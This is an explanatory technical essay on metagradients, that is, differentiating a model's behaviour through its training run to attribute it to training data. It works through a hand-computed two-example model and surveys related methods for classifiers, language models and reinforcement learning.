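# Metagradients: explaining a trained model's behaviour by differentiating through its training

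## What a metagradient is and how it differs from an input gradient

A metagradient is the derivative of some aspect of a trained machine-learning model's behaviour with respect to some aspect of its training. Suppose a model that labels photographs calls a wolf a dog. For each image in the training set, a metagradient measures how much the model's confidence in "dog" would have changed if that image had counted slightly more during training. Computing it requires differentiating through the whole training run. Researchers use metagradients to explain a model's behaviour in terms of its training data and to find better ways of training.

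A model of this kind is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, from one in a toy model to billions in a large language model. Training sets the parameters using examples. For each example, a loss function compares the model's output with the right answer and returns a number that is small when the two agree. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent shifts every parameter a short way against its slope, computes the slopes at the new position, and repeats, often many thousands of times. The learning rate scales the size of each shift.

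The other tool is the chain rule. If a small change in p moves q three times as far, and a small change in q moves r twice as far, then a small change in p moves r six times as far. If p affects r by more than one route, the effects along the routes add up. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, describe the gradients of neural networks in the same way, as the product of the local derivatives along each path from one quantity to another, summed over all the paths. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for finding a network's gradients, computes that sum without listing the paths.

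### Training as a function

The chain rule applies to training as well as to a finished network, because a training run is also a very long computation and most of its operations have derivatives. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) write the whole run as a single function A, which takes a list of numbers z, the metaparameters, and returns the trained parameters A(z). A metaparameter is any continuous quantity, such as a learning rate, that is set before training and whose effect is being studied. Everything else about the run, including the architecture, the starting parameters and the order of the data, is part of A and stays fixed.

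A second function, φ, turns the trained parameters into a single number that stands for the behaviour to be explained. This is the measurement. It might be the model's loss on one test image, or the probability it assigns to one word. The only demand on φ is that it be differentiable in the parameters. Putting the two together gives

f(z) = φ(A(z)),

and the metagradient is the derivative of f with respect to z. It has one entry for each metaparameter.

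To explain a model by its training data, we multiply each example's loss by its own number, called the data weight. An example with weight 1 counts normally, and one with weight 0 drops out. The values in between let us differentiate with respect to the weight, which we couldn't do with a yes-or-no choice to include the example. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, write the weight as 1 + ε, so that ε = 0 is the actual run and ε = −1 is the run without the example. When the data weights are the metaparameters, entry i of the metagradient is the response of the measurement to an infinitesimal change in the weight of training example i, as Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) state in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*.

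The metagradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, because it is a slope at the weights the model actually had. Using it to estimate what would have happened if an example had been absent means extrapolating that slope far from those weights, and only retraining can show whether the estimate is accurate.

### Two examples and one parameter

All of this fits in a model small enough to work by hand. Its prediction for an input x is θx, where θ is the only parameter. There are two training examples:

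- a, with input x = 1 and correct answer y = 2
- b, with input x = 1 and correct answer y = 0

The two contradict each other, so the best the model can do is compromise. The loss on each example is half the squared error times the data weight, which makes the total

L(θ) = w_a · ½(θ − 2)² + w_b · ½θ²

with both weights equal to 1. Training starts at θ = 0 and takes two steps at a learning rate of 0.25, using both examples each time (a "full-batch" step). The slope of the total loss is (θ − 2) + θ, or 2θ − 2. At the start that is −2, so θ moves up by 0.25 × 2 to 0.5. There the slope is −1, and θ moves up by another 0.25 to 0.75. More steps would carry it on towards 1, halfway between the two answers, but the run ends here. The measurement is the prediction at x = 1, which is simply θ, so it comes out at 0.75.

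How much did a contribute to that 0.75, and how much did b? With the weights left in as symbols, one training step is

θ(new) = θ − 0.25 · [w_a(θ − 2) + w_b θ].

Now nudge w_a. It enters the step by two routes. One is in plain sight, as the factor in front of (θ − 2). The other hides inside θ, because the current value of θ already depends on w_a through all the earlier steps. The chain rule adds the two. Writing D for the derivative of θ with respect to w_a,

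D(new) = (1 − 0.25 × 2) · D − 0.25 · (θ − 2).

At the start D is 0, because the starting value doesn't depend on the data. The first step gives D = 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the second gives D = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.625. For b, the first term has the same form and the second becomes −0.25 · θ, so D is 0 after the first step and −0.125 after the second.

| | θ | Derivative for a | Derivative for b |
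|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After step 2 | 0.75 | 0.625 | −0.125 |

So the metagradient is 0.625 for a and −0.125 for b. We can check the value for a by raising its weight from 1 to 1.01 and running the two steps again. θ then ends at about 0.75624, a rise of 0.00624, compared with the 0.00625 predicted by the metagradient.

The signs are as expected, since training on a moves the prediction up towards 2 and training on b moves it down towards 0. Although the two examples are equally far from the compromise at 1, a counts five times as much as b because of where training started. At θ = 0 the model already gets b exactly right, so the loss on b has zero slope and b contributes nothing to the first step. It has an effect only after a has moved the parameter away from 0. A different starting point would have given different numbers from the same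 two examples.

The metagradient also depends on the input being explained, through φ. If the measurement were the prediction at x = 2, it would equal 2θ, and both entries would double to 1.25 and −0.25. Chen and colleagues split the metagradient in the same way for large models. One factor describes how the final parameters change with the data weights and is the same for every behaviour. The other describes how the measurement changes with the final parameters. The input or behaviour being studied is usually called the query.

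Carrying derivatives along with the training like this is called forward-mode differentiation. *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) compares it with reverse-mode differentiation. Forward mode is easy to follow but impractical for large training sets, because a million examples would need a million running derivatives, each as long as the list of parameters. Reverse mode starts from the measurement and works backwards through the training, computing all million entries of the metagradient in one pass.

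### Where the second derivatives come in

The factor 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 in the calculation above separates a metagradient from an ordinary gradient. The 0.25 is the learning rate. The 2 is the second derivative of the loss, because the slope, 2θ − 2, changes by 2 for every unit that θ moves. Each training step contains a gradient, so differentiating the step brings in second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. This is why people describe metagradients as higher-order gradients, even though a metagradient is only a first derivative of f.

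In the example, the factor is the fraction of the first step's effect that remains after the second. Extra weight on a in the first step raises θ by 0.5 per unit of weight. But a higher θ is closer to the minimum, where the slope is gentler, so the second step is shorter and the increase shrinks to 0.25. The direct effect of a's extra weight in the second step adds another 0.375.

With more than one parameter, the second derivatives form a square table, the Hessian, with a row and a column for each parameter. The single number 0.5 then becomes a matrix, the identity minus the learning rate times the Hessian. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) uses factors of this form in its formula for how down-weighting an example changes the final parameters, with averaged curvature matrices in place of the exact ones at each step. Each later step multiplies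 an example's earlier effect on the parameters by a factor like this. If every factor were 0.5, ten later steps would shrink the effect about a thousandfold. Factors larger than 1 in size would increase it, and over a long run they can make a small effect very large.

The Hessian of a billion-parameter model has a billion times a billion entries, too many to store in practice, but the calculation only needs the Hessian multiplied by a vector. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, point out that an extra round of differentiation gives this product exactly, and that the time for the backward pass still grows linearly with the number of training steps.

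### The gradient with respect to the input

Most people who have seen gradients used as explanations have seen input gradients. An input gradient is the derivative of a finished model's output with respect to its input, with the parameters held fixed. In the two-example model the output is θx with θ = 0.75, so the input gradient is 0.75, and a small increase in x raises the prediction by three-quarters as much. Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, notes that for any linear model this derivative is just the coefficient that statisticians read off a regression, and proposes using it in the same way for models that have no such coefficients. He tried this on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Averaged over the test reviews, the derivative was 0.096 for "excellent" and −0.160 for "worst". A crude classifier that only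 added up these word averages agreed with the network on about 99.6% of the test reviews, so the input gradients captured nearly everything about how the network used words to classify them.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a saliency map that shows the same derivative for an image, highlighting the areas that bear on one class. A saliency map can mislead where the output has levelled off, since a pixel may matter a great deal and still have a slope near zero. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank baseline to the input and multiplying by the distance travelled. In the two-example model, going from x = 0 to x = 1 again gives 0.75, because the slope is constant.

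Du and colleagues interpret an input gradient counterfactually, as the best guess at how the output would change if the input moved slightly in some direction. They also note that researchers dispute how reliable and faithful input-gradient methods are. Even if these methods were perfect, they would give no information about a or b.

We can prove this with the toy model. Suppose we replace a and b with two identical examples, each with x = 1 and y = 1. The total slope is still 2θ − 2, so θ again goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75. The finished model is the same, and so is every saliency map or integrated gradient computed from it. The metagradient, however, is now 0.25 for each example instead of 0.625 and −0.125. The original examples pulled the prediction in opposite directions and the new ones pull it in the same direction, but this difference can't be recovered from the final parameter.

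| | What varies | What stays fixed | Question it can answer | Two-example model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training gradient | The parameters | The data and their weights | Which way should the next step go? | −2, then −1 |
| Input gradient | The input to the finished model | The parameters | Which parts of this input is the output sensitive to? | 0.75 |
| Metagradient | Data weights or other metaparameters, and the parameters along with them | The query, the starting point, the rest of the training recipe | Which training examples raised or lowered this output? | 0.625 for a, −0.125 for b |

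*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) makes much the same distinction. It says that earlier work explained predictions in terms of a fixed model, "but how can we explain where the model came from?" The two kinds of explanation answer different questions. An input gradient is the right tool for a doctor who wants to know whether a classifier used the tumour or the hospital's stamp in the corner of the scan, a question that a list of training scans answers indirectly at best. But to find out why the classifier learned to use stamps, she would need to look at the training scans.

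An input gradient can be computed from the finished model alone, while a metagradient requires the training data, the training code and the starting parameters. For most commercial models, only the developer has these.

A metagradient can be a derivative with respect to pixels, if the pixels belong to a training image. Koh and Liang considered this case, asking how a prediction would change if somebody slightly altered a training image. A derivative with respect to the pixels of a test image is an input gradient instead, because the test image, unlike the training image, had no effect on the model's parameters.

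The meaning of a positive entry depends on the measurement and the sign convention, and a reader who mixes up the conventions will draw the opposite conclusion. In the toy model, a positive entry means that more weight on the example raises the prediction. When the measurement is a loss, it means that more weight makes the model worse. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) follow this convention in *MathaMAGICal*, where they trained small language models to do arithmetic, so their positive scores mark harmful data. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the opposite sign, so a positive score marks an example whose removal should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

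### Origins

The idea comes from both statistics and the tuning of learning algorithms. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator, a rule such as the mean or median that turns data into a number. He was interested in robustness, or how far small disturbances in the data could throw the estimate off. In *Gradient-Based Optimization of Hyperparameters*, Bengio (2000) wanted to replace trial and error in choosing a learning algorithm's settings, called hyperparameters. He derived the gradient of a model-selection score with respect to those settings, and his formula already included second derivatives of the training loss. Maclaurin and colleagues then chained derivatives backwards through the entire training of a small neural network and called the result a hypergradient. They treated the training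 data as hyperparameters too, and in one experiment they started from ten blank images and adjusted every pixel until the images worked as a training set for recognising handwritten digits.

Koh and Liang brought the statistical line of work into machine learning as a way of explaining predictions. They used the phrase "differentiate through the training", but they computed a closed formula at the end point of training, which skips the individual steps. Bae and colleagues credit Hara and colleagues (2019) with following those steps to explain predictions. Meanwhile, tuning had grown in scale, and *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud, 2020) tuned millions of settings at once, also using a formula for the end point.

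In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues introduced an algorithm that computes exact derivatives through thousands of training steps for models with billions of parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, applied it to data weights. When they removed a random 1% of a small image classifier's training images and retrained, the losses predicted from the metagradient had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. Lee and colleagues later tried the method on an 86-million-parameter language model that they trained from scratch. The method's results matched retraining closely over short stretches of training, but the numbers overflowed over the full run of 30,518 steps.

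Many authors write "meta-gradient", and a good share of them use it to tune a learner. They compute the derivative, change the learning rate or the choice of data accordingly, and train again. Engstrom and colleagues use it this way, both to select training data and to poison it. The arithmetic is identical to that in *MAGIC*, but explanation requires more accuracy than tuning. A derivative for tuning only has to point in roughly the right direction, since the next round of training will reveal a bad step. An explanation needs the individual numbers to be right, because there is no next round to reveal errors.

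## Choosing what to vary in training and what to measure

Explaining a behaviour with a metagradient requires choosing a metaparameter and a measurement, and deciding whether the explanation should cover one particular model or every model that the same training recipe could have produced. Two people who make these choices differently can attribute a classifier's mistaking a wolf for a dog to different training images, even if both calculate correctly.

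### What to vary

Most explanations vary the weight of a whole training example, but any number that the training steps depend on smoothly can be a metaparameter. The table lists the common choices and assumes that the measurement rises as the behaviour gets stronger. The last column applies them to the two-example model, whose prediction at x = 1 was 0.75 after two steps.

| Metaparameter | What a large positive score means | Two-example model |
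|---|---|---|
| Weight of a whole example | Counting this example more throughout training would strengthen the behaviour | 0.625 for a, −0.125 for b |
| Weight of one token | Counting this one word of a document more would strengthen the behaviour | (no tokens) |
| A pixel, or other input value, of a training example | A higher value at this spot in the training example would strengthen the behaviour | 0.5 for a, −0.25 for b |
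| Label of a training example | A higher "correct answer" for this example would strengthen the behaviour | 0.375 for each |
| Learning rate at one step | A longer step at this moment in training would strengthen the behaviour | 1 for each step |
| Weight at one step only | Counting this example more at this step, and at no other, would strengthen the behaviour | a: 0.25, then 0.375; b: 0, then −0.125 |

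The row for labels may look odd, since a had five times the effect of b when we varied the weights. A weight multiplies an example's whole pull on the parameter, and b has little pull to multiply, because the model starts out getting b right. Raising a label adds the same small pull to every step, whichever example the label belongs to. The first step contributes 0.25, which shrinks to 0.125 by the end, and the second step contributes another 0.25. So "how much did b matter?" has no answer until we say what about b might have been different. (When labels are categories, they need a continuous version first, such as "99% wolf, 1% dog".)

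Weighting tokens instead of whole documents gives a finer explanation of a language model's behaviour. The model trains on a document by predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, and the document's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses. By the chain rule, the token scores therefore add up to the document's score. A long article can score close to zero even though one of its sentences strongly increases the behaviour, if another sentence reduces it by the same amount.

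One of Engstrom and colleagues' examples of a metaparameter is a separate learning rate for each training step. Scores for these learning rates show when in training a behaviour took shape, but each score covers a whole batch of data rather than a single example.

Giving an example a weight that acts at only one training step shows which example had an effect and when. For an example already in the training set, the one-step scores add up to its ordinary score, as 0.25 and 0.375 add up to 0.625 for a. Engstrom and colleagues select data with a surrogate of this type, which adds each example's loss at a single step k. The scores depend on k, which is a drawback for explanation. In the two-example model, b scores 0 at the first step, but at the second its score is a third the size of a's and has the opposite sign.

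### NormGrad, an early method that looked one step ahead

*NormGrad* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2019) studies which parts of an image matter for training a network on it. Its method is intermediate between saliency maps and metagradients.

It relies on a property of convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The gradient for those weights is therefore a sum with one term per position. NormGrad scores position u by the size of its term,

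m(u) = ‖x(u)‖ · ‖g(u)‖,

where x(u) is the layer's input at that position and g(u) is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. The double bars stand for the length of a vector. One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to compute the whole map.

The formula uses only the sizes of the contributions, so it ignores their direction. Suppose two positions contribute +3 and −2 to the gradient of some weight. The gradient is 1, but the map shows 3 and 2. Rebuffi and colleagues saw this in a picture of a cat and a dog, where the map highlighted both animals even though they had targeted the class "tiger cat". Grad-CAM, a widely used saliency method, picked out the cat better. But in one network it gave usable maps at only the last two of the five depths they tried, while NormGrad gave them at all five.

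Their remedy was to look one training step ahead. They replaced the loss on the image with the loss after one further gradient step on the same image:

ℓ(θ − ε∇ℓ(θ, x), x), with ε = 0.0005.

Differentiating this brings in the identity minus ε times the Hessian, the same kind of factor that carried effects from one step to the next in the two-example model. Rebuffi and colleagues approximated the Hessian term by comparing gradients at two nearby settings of the parameters, which increased the computation to four forward and backward passes. The new map mainly highlighted the cat. Reversing the direction of the step gave a map of the pixels that would make the model worse, which highlighted the dog. On images without a strong competing class, the maps with and without the extra step looked much the same.

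NormGrad differentiates only through an imaginary extra training step after the real training has finished, and it uses the same image as both training example and query. Its saliency map therefore can't show whether the image's pixels affected the parameters the network learned, which is what a metagradient with respect to training pixels measures. The evidence is also thin, because Rebuffi and colleagues compared maps by eye on a few pictures and didn't blank out the highlighted regions and retrain.

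### What to measure

The measurement has to change smoothly with the model's parameters, which rules out measurements such as test accuracy. Accuracy stays constant under small parameter changes and jumps when an answer flips between right and wrong, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Researchers use a smoother quantity instead, most often the loss on a given answer.

A loss can also be flat at the trained model's parameters. Suppose the query in the two-example model is x = 1 and its correct answer is 0.75. The loss is ½(θ − 0.75)², and its slope at θ = 0.75 is zero, so a and b both score zero even though they are the entire reason the model answers 0.75. The metagradient of a loss describes what would change the error, and a model that is already right has no error to change. If we want to know where a correct answer came from, we should measure the answer itself.

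For language models, the basic quantity to measure is the log-probability of an answer, which is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, and three documents in its training data look relevant. The numbers are metagradients with respect to each document's weight.

| Document | Log-probability of "Sydney" | Log-probability of "Canberra" | "Sydney" minus "Canberra" | Average for the right answer over 100 capitals |
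|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz sheet with one-word answers about capitals | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Travel article that calls Sydney the capital | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.40 | −0.001 |
| Encyclopaedia entry on Canberra | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.35 | 0.004 |

If we measure the log-probability of "Sydney", the quiz sheet ranks first because it taught the model to answer such questions with the name of a city. That is correct, but it isn't what someone investigating the mistake wants to know. Subtracting the log-probability of "Canberra" cancels the effect of anything that raises both log-probabilities equally, and the travel article moves to the top. Differentiation is linear, so the fourth column is the second minus the third. Someone has to choose the alternative answer, though, and comparing "Sydney" with "Melbourne" might well have put a different document first.

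The difference in log-probabilities has another advantage when each answer is a single token. It equals the difference between the raw scores that the network computes before turning them into probabilities, so, unlike the loss on a correct answer, it doesn't flatten out as the model becomes certain.

Averaging over many prompts suits questions about a general ability, such as what taught the model geography, but it is a poor way to find the source of a particular error. In the last column, the quiz sheet is far ahead again, and the travel article has almost no effect because its one wrong fact affects one prompt in a hundred. The measured number can also come from inside the network, for instance from an attention head or a learned feature.

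### One run or the average of many

Training involves chance. The starting parameters are usually random, and so is the order of the data, so the same training set can produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom work out what this does to predictions. Let f(w) be the measurement after training with data weights w, let f̂(w) be a prediction of it, and let E stand for the average over training randomness. Then

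E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²].

The first term on the right is the reducible error, the squared distance between the prediction and the average outcome. A better method can bring it down to zero. The second term is the irreducible error, the variance of the outcomes. It doesn't contain f̂, so no attribution method can affect it.

We can add chance to the two-example model by tossing a coin to decide whether θ starts at 1 or −1. The final prediction is 1 in one case and 0.5 in the other. Without the result of the toss, the best estimate of the final prediction is the average, 0.75, which has a squared error of 0.0625 in both cases. The metagradient also depends on the toss. For b, it is −0.375 when θ starts at 1 and +0.125 when θ starts at −1. It is positive in the second case because b pulls the prediction up towards 0 from below. The average metagradient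 is −0.125, which differs from the value in either run.

Ilyas and Engstrom use single-model attribution, which predicts how a particular training run would have turned out with different training data. They hold the starting parameters, the data order and every other source of randomness fixed, so f(w) has only one possible value and there is no irreducible error. Averaging single-model predictions over many random seeds gives a prediction for the training recipe in general, but requires many training runs.

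Single-model attribution is the right choice when the question concerns one existing model, such as a deployed chatbot that gave somebody dangerous advice. It is a poor basis for deciding what to leave out of the next model's training data, because the next run will have a different seed. In the coin-toss model, a developer who looked only at the run from −1 would conclude that b raises the prediction, which is false on average and for every run from 1.

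Averaging over training runs also loses information. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models and studies how that distribution changes when an example is removed. It allows several definitions of influence. Mean influence compares the average measurement with and without the example, variance influence compares the variances, and Wasserstein influence compares the whole distributions by how far the outcomes in one would have to move to match the other.

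The coin-toss model shows how far these can disagree. The figures below come from actually retraining without each example.

| Training data | Start at 1 | Start at −1 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| Without a | 0.5625 | −0.5625 | 0 | 0.316 |
| Without b | 1.4375 | 0.3125 | 0.875 | 0.316 |

Removing a shifts the mean by 0.75 and removing b shifts it by only 0.125, so b hardly matters if we measure only the mean. But removing either one multiplies the variance by five, because the loss has half the curvature with one example left, and training then removes less of the difference between the two starting points.

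Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in neural networks. In a small regression task, removing one example moved the average prediction most, while removing another changed the distribution of predictions most. Removing the second shifted the average only modestly but made the retrained models disagree sharply with one another. To avoid retraining for every example, they trained the model several times, used a derivative to estimate how each run would have ended without the example, and compared the two sets of results. They also used this method to find handwritten digits whose removal would lower the variance of a measurement without moving its mean much, and retraining confirmed the predicted effect.

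This is the right view when reliability is the concern. If a bad behaviour appears in one training run out of five, its average strength across runs is low, and data that barely affect that average may still determine whether the behaviour appears.

Researchers had reported that influence scores fail to predict how removing one example and retraining changes a model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that removing a single example from a large dataset shifts the distribution of results across training runs so little that detecting the shift through the noise takes a great many runs. The noise can produce a low correlation in such a test even when the scores are accurate. Fixing the randomness, as in single-model attribution, removes that noise.

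### When the model produces its own training data

So far, we have assumed that changing the weight of one example leaves the other examples unchanged. This assumption fails in reinforcement learning, where the model, called a policy, chooses actions and receives rewards, and training makes well-rewarded actions more probable. For a language model, the action is usually a piece of text. The updated policy then generates the data for the next round. Giving one reward slightly more weight therefore changes the parameters directly, and also changes which actions the policy takes next and learns from.

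An invented example shows the size of the second effect. After one round of training, a policy presses a rewarded button with probability p = 0.5. In round two it presses a button once more. If it presses the rewarded one, training raises p by 0.2; otherwise p doesn't change. We measure the final p. Suppose extra weight on a reward in round one had raised p by a tiny amount δ. If we hold the press in round two fixed, the final p rises by δ, whichever button was pressed. But the expected final value is p + 0.2p = 1.2p, so the true average effect is 1.2δ. Holding the press fixed leaves out 0.2δ, which comes from the policy being slightly more likely to press the rewarded button in round two and learn from it.

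Backpropagation misses this path because a sampled action is a discrete event with no slope. Its probability does have a slope. The average outcome is a sum of terms P·F, where P is the probability of a sample and F the measurement that results from it. The product rule turns the derivative of each term into P∇F + F∇P, and since ∇P = P∇log P, the whole derivative is again an average over samples:

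∇E[F] = E[∇F + F · ∇log P].

The term F · ∇log P is the score-function term. In the button example, ∇F is 1 in both cases. When the policy hits the rewarded button, F is 0.7 and the slope of log p is 2, so the total is 1 + 1.4 = 2.4. When it misses, F is 0.5 and the slope of log(1 − p) is −2, so the total is 1 − 1 = 0. The average is the correct 1.2, but each run now gives either 2.4 or 0, whereas the incomplete formula gave 1 every time, which was slightly too low.

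Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, measured both the bias and the variance of metagradient estimates. They tuned two learning rates for an agent that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. The metagradient led to the same setting as brute-force comparison of slightly different rates when it included the score-function term, but moved the rates away from the best nearby setting when it didn't. The full estimate, which includes the term, had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than that of the simplest estimate, which omits the term and differentiates through a single update. The full estimate's variance also grows with the amount of data in each round, because every sample in the batch adds its own ∇log P.

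Ordinary reinforcement learning reduces such noise by subtracting a baseline, a guess at the typical outcome. In the button example, subtracting 0.6 from F would give exactly 1.2 in both cases. Vuorio and colleagues show that the usual baseline introduces a bias here, because the agent learned that baseline from the data whose effect the term is supposed to capture.

Most earlier work on metagradients in reinforcement learning left out the score-function term, and the metagradients were still noisy. Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *One Step at a Time*, tuned four settings of an agent learning the game Snake, and varied how many future updates they differentiated through. The final score was 67 with fixed settings, 85 when they differentiated through one update, 114 with three, 97 with five and 86 with ten. The standard deviation of the metagradient was 4.6 times its one-update value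 with three updates, 8.6 times with five and 23.5 times with ten. These are averages over only three seeds. The noise came from differentiating through more randomly sampled updates, and the score-function term would have added to it.

Fixing the random seed doesn't make single-model attribution work here. With a fixed seed, an infinitesimal change in the policy almost never changes which action it samples, so the derivative of that run equals the incomplete derivative, which holds the samples fixed. But a change of realistic size, such as removing an example, does change some actions, and everything after the first changed action may be different.

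Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, argues that there are two questions about the effect of a training event, and that researchers should say which one they mean. The first keeps all the later data fixed, while the second keeps the history up to the event and lets the altered learner collect the rest again. Rege constructs a case in which the same event helps by one standard and harms by the other. He also proves that, in general, the second answer cannot be recovered from any amount of information about runs with fixed data. It can be recovered in a restricted setting where the learner affects its future data only through known action probabilities, and where the original learner had some chance of taking every action the altered one might take.

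One way around the problem is to limit attribution to a stretch of training in which the data are fixed. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a single round of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly collects a batch of experience and updates the policy on it. The paper uses two measurements. The first is the log-probability of a particular action in a particular situation. The second is a substitute for total reward, which is noisy and depends on the policy's own choices. The substitute averages the log-probabilities of actions taken by a reference policy, weighting each by the action's advantage, an estimate of how much better than usual the action was.

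One method scores each record by multiplying its training gradient with the gradient of the measurement. This is crude because it ignores how later updates change that record's effect, but the score was still informative. In a grid-navigation game, many of the records it scored as most harmful had an advantage estimate with the wrong sign, so training was rewarding bad moves and punishing good ones.

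Looking at only one round can misjudge a sample's effect, however. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, removed samples from the training of a simulated moon lander and tracked the effects over several rounds. Some samples that looked harmful within their own round proved beneficial later. Their method uses the Hessian factor to carry a sample's effect through every later update, and adds a score-function term to account for the resulting change in later samples.

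They then tested whether the extra term improves the predictions on two simulated walking robots. They removed subsets of the data, retrained with fresh samples and computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual results.

| Method | LDS, Ant | LDS, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient products only | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Effects carried through later updates, samples fixed | 0.191 | 0.218 |
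| The same, with the score-function term | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Following the effect through later updates helped considerably, but the score-function term added almost nothing. Liu and colleagues prove that the relative error from ignoring this term grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds if the learning rate is small and falls steadily. Hu and colleagues had warned that such errors might compound exponentially.

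That result is encouraging but narrow. The test covered two consecutive rounds, with a penalty that discouraged the policy from changing much between them, so the samples could change only a little. With correlations near 0.2, a moderate improvement could also be hard to see. Vuorio and colleagues found that the term mattered, but they varied learning rates that affect an agent's whole lifetime of updates, rather than one record among thousands. Liu and colleagues leave open when the sampling path becomes dominant. In the button example, the missing part was proportional to how much the policy could learn from one lucky press. This suggests that a reward that first leads a policy to try a new strategy may have most of its effect through the data that follow, and a score computed with those data held fixed would omit that effect.

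## Computing the exact metagradient

If the training data don't depend on the model, then once we have chosen the metaparameters and the measurement, the metagradient is the derivative of a very long computer program. Standard software can differentiate such a program exactly, up to rounding error. The difficulty is memory, because the calculation runs backwards through training and needs values that training normally discards.

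### Forward and reverse mode

The standard software uses automatic differentiation, which breaks a program into elementary operations with known derivatives, such as additions and multiplications, and combines those derivatives by the chain rule. We checked the value for a in the two-example model differently, by nudging an input and running the program again. Nudging takes one extra training run per data weight, or 50,000 extra runs for 50,000 images.

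The chain rule expresses the derivative of a training run as a product of tables called Jacobians, one for each step. A step's Jacobian lists how each number after the step changes with each number before it. As Maclaurin and colleagues explain, forward mode and reverse mode differ only in the order in which they multiply the Jacobians. Forward mode starts from the inputs, and reverse mode from the final result.

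Forward and reverse mode give the same metagradient, but forward mode has to track the derivative of every parameter with respect to every data weight. For a model with a million parameters and 50,000 data weights, that is 50 billion numbers. Reverse mode tracks only a million, the derivatives of the measurement with respect to each parameter.

A short primer in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that the computation needed for a full table of derivatives grows with the number of inputs in forward mode and with the number of outputs in reverse mode. Reverse mode therefore suits attributing one behaviour to a training set, which involves one output and a great many inputs. Forward mode would be the better choice if the only metaparameter were a single learning rate, because it can discard each step as soon as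 the next one is done.

Reverse mode can't do that, because it starts at the end of training and the derivatives of the early steps depend on values from early in the run. In the two-example model, the effect of a's weight at the first step depends on the value of θ at that step, which was 0. Every method below has to recover such values in reverse order. They differ mainly in how much they store and how much they recompute.

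### Differentiating one step at a time

The simplest approach is to have the software differentiate the whole training run as one program, storing the result of every elementary operation. One step of the two-example model takes six operations (subtract 2 from θ, multiply by w_a, multiply θ by w_b, add, multiply by 0.25, subtract from θ), so the software stores six results per step. A real network produces a separate set of intermediate results for every example in every batch. According to Engstrom and colleagues, this approach would need terabytes of storage even for MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits used to test toy models.

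Step-wise differentiation avoids most of this storage by keeping only the optimizer state after each step. The optimizer state is everything that the training algorithm carries from one step to the next, and in plain gradient descent it is just the parameters. Given the state before a step and the batch of data used in it, the software can redo the step, differentiate it and discard the intermediate results. Write s₀ for the initial state and s_T for the state after the last of T steps. The calculation then goes as follows:

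1. Train the model and save every state from s₀ to s_T.
2. Compute the gradient of the measurement with respect to the final state s_T. This is the sensitivity, which lists how much the measurement would change if each number in the state changed slightly.
3. Load the state before the last step, along with the batch used in that step.
4. Multiply the sensitivity by the derivative of the step with respect to the data weights, holding the loaded state fixed. Record the result as this step's contribution.
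5. Multiply the sensitivity by the derivative of the step with respect to the loaded state. This gives the sensitivity for the loaded state.
6. Repeat 3 to 5 for each earlier step until reaching s₀, then add up the recorded contributions. The sum is the metagradient.

In the two-example model the measurement is θ itself, so the sensitivity starts at 1. Before the second step, θ was 0.5. The step subtracts 0.25 · [w_a(θ − 2) + w_b θ], so the derivative of the updated θ is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 with respect to w_a and −0.25 × 0.5 = −0.125 with respect to w_b. Its derivative with respect to the previous θ is 0.5, which becomes the sensitivity for the first step. The first step, from θ = 0, works the same way, with its derivatives multiplied by this sensitivity.

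| Step | Sensitivity after the step | θ before the step | Contribution of a | Contribution of b | Sensitivity passed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.5 |
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sum | | | 0.625 | −0.125 | |

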